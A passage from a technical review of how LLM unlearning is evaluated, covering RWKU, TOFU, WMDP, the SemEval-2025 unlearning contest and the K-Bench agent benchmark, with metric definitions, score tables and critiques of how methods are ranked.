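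RWKU's forget score can also miss a large change. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the refusal reward lowered the score by only 3.6 points, although the judge found that the model refused or avoided 95% of the held-out questions and leaked in under 7%. Before training, almost every answer leaked. The training prompts were all questions. As with rejection tuning, the likely explanation is that a model trained to refuse questions may still fill in blanks.

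The rubric model's behaviour may not be what anyone wants. When asked which martial art Bruce Lee created, one such model produced an answer about taekwondo and action films. Most users would probably prefer a plain "I don't know". Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that the answer is generic and contains doubtful details.

The study is small, with ten people and one training run per condition, and it relies on a language model as the judge. The comparison of rewards also favours the rubric. The larger models' initial answers were too similar for the rewards to separate them well, so the team first fine-tuned the models to produce some broad-topic answers, which the rubric rewards. These limitations do little to weaken the main finding, because the rubric model leaks so much less than the anti-refusal model. Leakage for the middle half of the ten people ranges from 0% to 5% with the rubric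 model and from 18% to 72% with the anti-refusal model.

A model can also score well on RWKU by giving empty replies. Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, unlearned RWKU targets from diffusion language models, which start from a masked reply and fill in its words over several steps. Their method had the lowest forget scores on most of RWKU's probes, and between 35% and 60% of its replies to them were empty. They argue that an empty reply is safer than a fluent one because it cannot leak the fact or state a false one. This is a fair argument for suppression, but ROUGE-L scores both an empty reply and a confident falsehood as zero, so the benchmark cannot show which of the two a method produces.

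### Small changes to the questions

RWKU at least varies the form of its probes. A broader criticism is that evaluations usually ask forget questions and retain questions separately. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated unlearning this way. They then made harmless changes to two popular benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or launch cyberattacks.

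One test on TOFU combined two questions in a single prompt, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained with preference optimization to refuse forget-set questions refused the whole prompt. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to spot forget-set questions, also tended to refuse both, though in one example it answered both correctly and so leaked the forgotten name. Both methods had done well when the questions were asked separately. GA had a lower retain score on separate questions, but pairing them hardly changed that score.

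One test on WMDP replaced a wrong answer option in harmless questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The right answer was still there, and the original model generally did slightly better than before. But accuracy fell by 28% for a model unlearned with RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of hazardous text. RMU had apparently trained the model to fail whenever certain words appeared.

Thaker and colleagues also show that a method can do well on a benchmark just by detecting particular words. On TOFU, a filter that blocks any exchange containing a forgotten author's full name correctly handled at least 99.7% of forget questions and every retain question. On WMDP, ECO's classifier had learned to rely on the word "college", which appeared in an introductory line that the test software added to many of the harmless questions. Without that line, the classifier's accuracy was 37%, worse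 than guessing.

They ran none of these experiments on RWKU and criticise it by argument alone. Since RWKU does not specify what data to forget, they argue, the test questions define the target, and researchers may tune their methods to those questions. RWKU is also designed on the assumption that a model can lose everything about a person and keep all neighbouring knowledge. If the two overlap, a perfect score on both may be impossible. They note that none of RWKU's baseline methods did well on both, though the methods could also just be poor. Without a retrained model for comparison, nobody can tell how much neighbouring knowledge a proper removal would erase. RWKU can still show that one method beats another on both scores, but not how far either is from the best possible result.

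In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), from the same group, extended the paired questions to RWKU. They found many duplicate or reworded items among its ordinary questions, so some facts count several times. They also judged that the neighbour questions were still loosely related to the targets, and wrote new retain questions about unrelated subjects such as car brands and sports clubs. Across the four benchmarks they modified, existing methods did much worse than on the originals, and GA often matched or beat newer methods.

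Changing the form of the question can reverse the ranking of unlearning methods. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked about forgotten facts indirectly, for example by asking for the continent of a person's citizenship instead of the country. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO removed 72% of the model's original accuracy on direct questions, and RMU removed 22%. On questions that the model has to answer by ruling out alternatives, NPO removed 31% and RMU 81%. Some of RMU's advantage on these questions could come from damage to the model's reasoning instead of forgetting.

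### Ten people out of 200

Several recent papers use only a small part of RWKU. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on the first ten people in RWKU's list, and Garber and Tirer use the same ten to compare their method with Lee and Jeong's. *RepSelect* (2026) also uses the first ten, but it removes the model's knowledge of all ten in one run and reports robustness only on the fill-in-the-blank questions.

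These papers also often relax the original task. RWKU's released data include ready-made text about each person, and Garber and Tirer train on it instead of having the model write its own. *RepSelect* adds a retain corpus about the next ten people on the list. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) builds one from Wikipedia passages about 50 other people. Retain text helps a method protect related knowledge, but the original methods had none to use.

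With only ten people, the choice of people affects the results. In the study by Balbastre and colleagues, the word filter lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's forget score by 17 points for the person at the lower quartile and by 38 points for the person at the upper quartile, with the same training settings.

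## SemEval-2025 Task 4 and OpenUnlearning: ranking methods and checking the metrics

Researchers who test their own unlearning method usually also choose the forget set, the training settings and the rival methods. In a competition, they don't control most of these choices. SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests, held one on unlearning in 2025, which Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues describe in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025). Twenty-four teams submitted more than 100 programs.

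### The data and the rules

The contest used LUME, which the organisers built for it. LUME has 1,387 short documents of three kinds:

- 393 invented stories of 150 to 200 words, written by the language model Mixtral 8x7B
- 405 invented biographies containing a birthday, phone number, email address, home address and US Social Security number (all from a range that no real person can have)
- 589 real biographies from Wikipedia

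About half of each kind belongs to the forget set and the rest to the retain set. The organisers fine-tuned two versions of the open model OLMo, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, until both models had memorised all the documents. The real biographies came from OLMo's published pretraining data, so the models had already been trained on them before the fine-tuning.

Teams developed their programs on a public part of the data, and the organisers ran them on a hidden part within a time limit. Teams could not upload finished models, because producing them would have required the hidden forget and retain sets. A team with those sets could have trained OLMo on the retain set alone and scored well without any unlearning.

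The contest has no retrained model to compare submissions against. The organisers say this would require repeating OLMo's pretraining. That is true for the real biographies, but for the invented documents they could have fine-tuned OLMo on the retain set alone, as was done with other models for TOFU and MUSE. Without that comparison, a lower score on the forget set always counts as better, as in RWKU.

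The final score has three parts. One is the task score, which is the harmonic mean of 12 scores, one for each combination of three document types, two tests and two sets (forget and retain). In the first test, the model continues a document and is scored with ROUGE-L. In the second, it answers a question and is scored on whether its answer exactly matches the correct one. Each forget-set score is subtracted from 1 before the mean is taken.

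The second part uses a membership inference attack that compares real biographies in the forget set with similar ones the model has not seen:

MIA score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

The third part is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The final score is the arithmetic mean of the three parts. A 7B model also had to score above 0.371 on MMLU, which is 75% of the target model's accuracy. The 1B model had no minimum because its accuracy was close to random guessing even before unlearning.

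### Results on the 7B model

The table shows the five best teams, one disqualified team and one of the organisers' baselines. The last column was calculated for this report from the published scores and was not used in the contest.

| 7B model | Task | MIA | MMLU | Official score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 |
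| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.52 |
| Gradient ascent (baseline) | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 | 0 |

The winning team, AILS-NTUA, used gradient difference, one of the oldest unlearning methods. The team trained small added matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of the model's own weights, and worked through the forget set in chunks, mixing each with a larger amount of retain data. Training only the adapters took less compute, which left time for more training steps and more retain data.

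It was the only one of the top five with a good MIA score, but unlearning damaged the model. MMLU accuracy fell from 0.494 to 0.443, and the model responded to some prompts with garbage. On the retain set, its continuations scored only 0.49 for stories and 0.56 for real biographies, so it lost much of the text it was supposed to keep.

SHA256 would have won without the MMLU floor. In *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Agrawal and Huang (2025) looked for the layers that hold personal facts. They added noise to a person's name inside the model so that it gave a wrong answer, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which brought the right answer back. This pointed to the first few layers, so they applied gradient difference only there. By their own measurement, MMLU accuracy fell from 0.509 to 0.275 (guessing would give 0.25). They suspect that the program trained for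 too long because the hidden data was about twice the size of the public data.

The official average would therefore have given first place to a model that had lost nearly all its measured general knowledge. The gradient ascent baseline shows the same problem more clearly, since without the floor, it would have beaten the fourth and fifth teams despite a task score of 0. As on MUSE, its MIA score is high only because the model is broken.

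The organisers' breakdown by type of document also appears to swap two teams' scores. The 12 scores listed for ZJUKLAB have a harmonic mean of 0.834, which is YNU's task score, and those listed for YNU have a harmonic mean of 0.944, which is ZJUKLAB's task score. ZJUKLAB's paper reports 0.944, so the overall table is probably right and the breakdown wrong. If so, ZJUKLAB's model preserved its knowledge of the retain set much better than the breakdown suggests.

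### Why ZJUKLAB scored 0.048 on privacy

An MIA score of 0.048 means an AUC of either 0.976, which would be under-unlearning, or 0.024, which would be over-unlearning, because the formula penalises both faults equally. Among the organisers' baselines, NPO scored 0.080 because the attack still worked almost perfectly, while gradient difference scored 0.382 because its AUC had dropped well below 0.5.

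Ramakrishna and colleagues take ZJUKLAB's low score as a sign that the information was still partly in the model, but the team's own experiments suggest otherwise. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with NPO, retain-set training and a KL penalty, using different settings so that one forgot too much and the other too little. They then merged the two sets of weight changes, dropping the smallest and averaging those that agreed in direction.

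| ZJUKLAB's models | Task score | AUC | MIA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets too much (public data) | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Forgets too little (public data) | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.364 |
| Merged (public data) | 0.939 | 0.501 | 0.997 |
| Merged (hidden data) | 0.944 | not published | 0.048 |

The hidden-data result closely resembles that of the model that forgets too much, so over-unlearning is the more likely explanation. The hidden dataset was also larger, so the same number of passes through it would have meant more updates. Xu and colleagues suggest only that the two datasets may have differed.

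They report that their merged model, despite a nearly perfect AUC of 0.501, often answered with strings of sixes, including when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The likely cause is that the invented biographies are full of digits, so repeating one is an easy way to lower the training loss. On 50 common-knowledge questions phrased like those in the forget set, the model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.35. MMLU accuracy on the public-data run was still 0.480, so the contest's utility test missed most of this damage.

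They also point out that ROUGE-L can miss an email address leaked in a long answer, and that rewording can hide retained knowledge from the question test. OLMo had an MIA AUC of 0.46 before the organisers fine-tuned it on the contest data, so a method that returned the model exactly to that state would get an MIA score of 0.92 instead of 1. This 0.08 shortfall is small compared with that of ZJUKLAB, which scored 0.048, but it shows why MUSE compares a model's AUC with that of a retrained model.

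The ranking depends heavily on how the organisers combine the three parts. If they had used a harmonic mean for the final score, as they did for the 12 task scores, AILS-NTUA would still be first, but Mr. Snuffleupagus would be second, YNU third and ZJUKLAB fourth among the published top five. SHA256 would fall behind AILS-NTUA even without a floor. This ranking is not clearly fairer, because Mr. Snuffleupagus would be second with a task score of only 0.387, and ZJUKLAB would drop solely because of the membership test. How fair that drop would be depends on how reliable the test is.

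### Testing the metrics on models with known contents

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 unlearning metrics by applying them to models whose knowledge they controlled. They used Llama 3.2 1B and the TOFU questions about 20 invented authors. They trained 30 models on the facts about these authors, presented in the original wording, in paraphrase or as biographies. They trained another 30 without those facts, using the retain set alone or with wrong answers or celebrity biographies added. They measured each metric's faithfulness by its AUC in separating the two groups.

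They then took about 400 models unlearned with eight different methods. For each metric, they kept those that the metric judged to have forgotten and that had lost no more than 20% of their utility, and put them through two stress tests:

- **Quantization.** They compressed each model to 4 bits. A metric loses marks if it then finds more of the forgotten knowledge.
- **Relearning.** They trained each unlearned model on the forget set for one epoch and did the same with a retrained model. If the metric rises by 0.4 for the unlearned model and by 0.2 for the retrained one, it gets 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The faster rise suggests that the unlearned model still held knowledge that the metric had missed.

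The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, where robustness is itself the harmonic mean of the two stress tests.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
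| MIA based on loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction Strength, the best of the 12, measures how much of an answer the model can complete by itself. The evaluator gives the model the question and the first k tokens of the true answer, and looks for the smallest k after which the model writes the rest exactly:

Extraction Strength = 1 − k / (length of the answer)

If each word counts as a token, the answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" has ten tokens. A model that writes all of it unaided has an Extraction Strength of 1. A model that has kept the sentence template but lost the fact may need to be given the first nine words before it adds "Fiction", which scores 0.1. ROUGE-L gave such a model 0.8. However, Dorna and colleagues note that Extraction Strength doesn't detect over-unlearning, since a ruined model also scores zero.

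The membership metrics work well for detecting whether a model has ever trained on the facts, but a model can pass them and then fail after compression, which agrees with the quantization results on MUSE. The SemEval contest did not test compressed models, so a good MIA score such as AILS-NTUA's is weak evidence that the text is gone. A very bad score is still a sign that something went wrong.

### SimNPO first, or gradient difference first

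Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods on the same TOFU task and 1B model, with 27 tuning runs for each. SimNPO came first. It changes NPO by dropping the comparison with the target model and adjusting for length. With p for the probability of a forget-set answer of n tokens, and δ for a fixed margin, it minimises

SimNPO loss = (2/β) × the average over the forget set of log(1 + e^δ × p^(β/n))

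plus the ordinary loss on the retain set. RMU, a close second, works on the model's internal activations. On forget-set text it pushes them towards a fixed random vector, and on retain-set text it keeps them close to the target model's.

Of the other methods, UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the true token. AltPO trains it to prefer plausible invented answers. The two "I don't know" methods train it to give that reply, one with ordinary training and the other with preference optimization.

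The forgetting score below combines four memorisation metrics, and a higher value means less of the knowledge remains. Privacy measures how closely the results of four membership attacks match those on the retrained model. The last two columns are harmonic means with and without privacy.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | With privacy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
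| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know", ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know", preference training | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Leaving privacy out of the ranking moves gradient difference from last place to first and drops SimNPO to sixth. Dorna and colleagues warn that the order depends this much on the ranking procedure, and they do not claim to have found the right one.

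The retrained model's scores help to choose between the two rankings. Its forgetting score is only 0.31, since it can still guess some answers. It scores 0.58 overall with privacy included, above all eight methods, but the same formula without privacy gives it about 0.47, below six of them. (The published table repeats 0.58 in both places.) If the aim is to match retraining, the ranking with privacy is better, even though its membership metrics are fragile.

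The tuning may have disadvantaged some methods. The team chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, since a company would not normally have a retrained model to tune against. This favours settings that forget too much, which lowers the privacy score. NPO might have ranked higher with settings that forget less. SimNPO and RMU also differ by only 0.01 on one small model, which is weak evidence that either is better.

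### K-Bench: the winner changes with the model

In *K-Bench* (September 2026), Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested 20 published unlearning methods on agents, which are models that reason in steps and call tools before answering. They invented 5,000 people, each with a birth date, address, occupation and employer, trained these facts into the weights of three models, and then tried to remove the facts about 1,000 of them. A query counts as a leak if the fact appears anywhere in the agent's trace, including its reasoning, its tool calls and a summary the tester asks for afterwards.

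Reading the whole trace makes a large difference. Before any unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B revealed the fact in its final answer on 15% of queries, and adding the summary raised this to 68%.

K-Bench's main score multiplies three quantities, so failure on any one brings the total close to zero:

K-Score = (1 − leakage) × (1 − change in answers about other people) × (1 − added agent failures)

None of the 20 methods demonstrably removed the facts. FLAT scored highest on Llama-3.1-8B (0.763), RMU on Mistral-7B (0.726) and LoKU on Qwen3.5-9B (0.743). FLAT, which trains the model to refuse, broke the agent on the other two models. On Llama, it beat a retrained model, which scored 0.669 because its agent often failed to finish a query. SimNPO, which ranked first in OpenUnlearning, broke the agent on all three models.

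In a smaller comparison of six methods with three training runs each, the choice of method explained 64% of the variation in scores, and the interaction between method and model explained another 24%. Methods that scored poorly on one model mostly scored poorly on the others, but the ranking of the best methods differed between models.

Some methods passed the agent test because the agent no longer worked. The Llama agent trained to say "I don't know" leaked very little, but it failed to complete 98% of the queries. When the testers gave the same model four options directly, it still picked the right fact 95% of the time, compared with 11% for the retrained model. The Qwen agent still completed 91% of queries after the same training.

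These results do not refute the methods' scores on other benchmarks, because Yu and colleagues used one shared training budget for most methods and adapted several of them, and the Llama agent already failed on about half the queries before unlearning. However, they found that OpenUnlearning's documented SimNPO settings preserved utility on TOFU but did not reproduce the published forgetting result. They also found that its UNDIAL code computed a different loss from the one in the UNDIAL paper, so the method ranked third as UNDIAL may not be the published one.

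K-Bench reports leak rates of 22% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B where TOFU and MUSE detect no leaks, but the leaked facts were in the agent's prompt or in a database it could search. The weights never contained those facts, so changing the weights could not remove them. A company that receives a deletion request also has to delete the record from its database.
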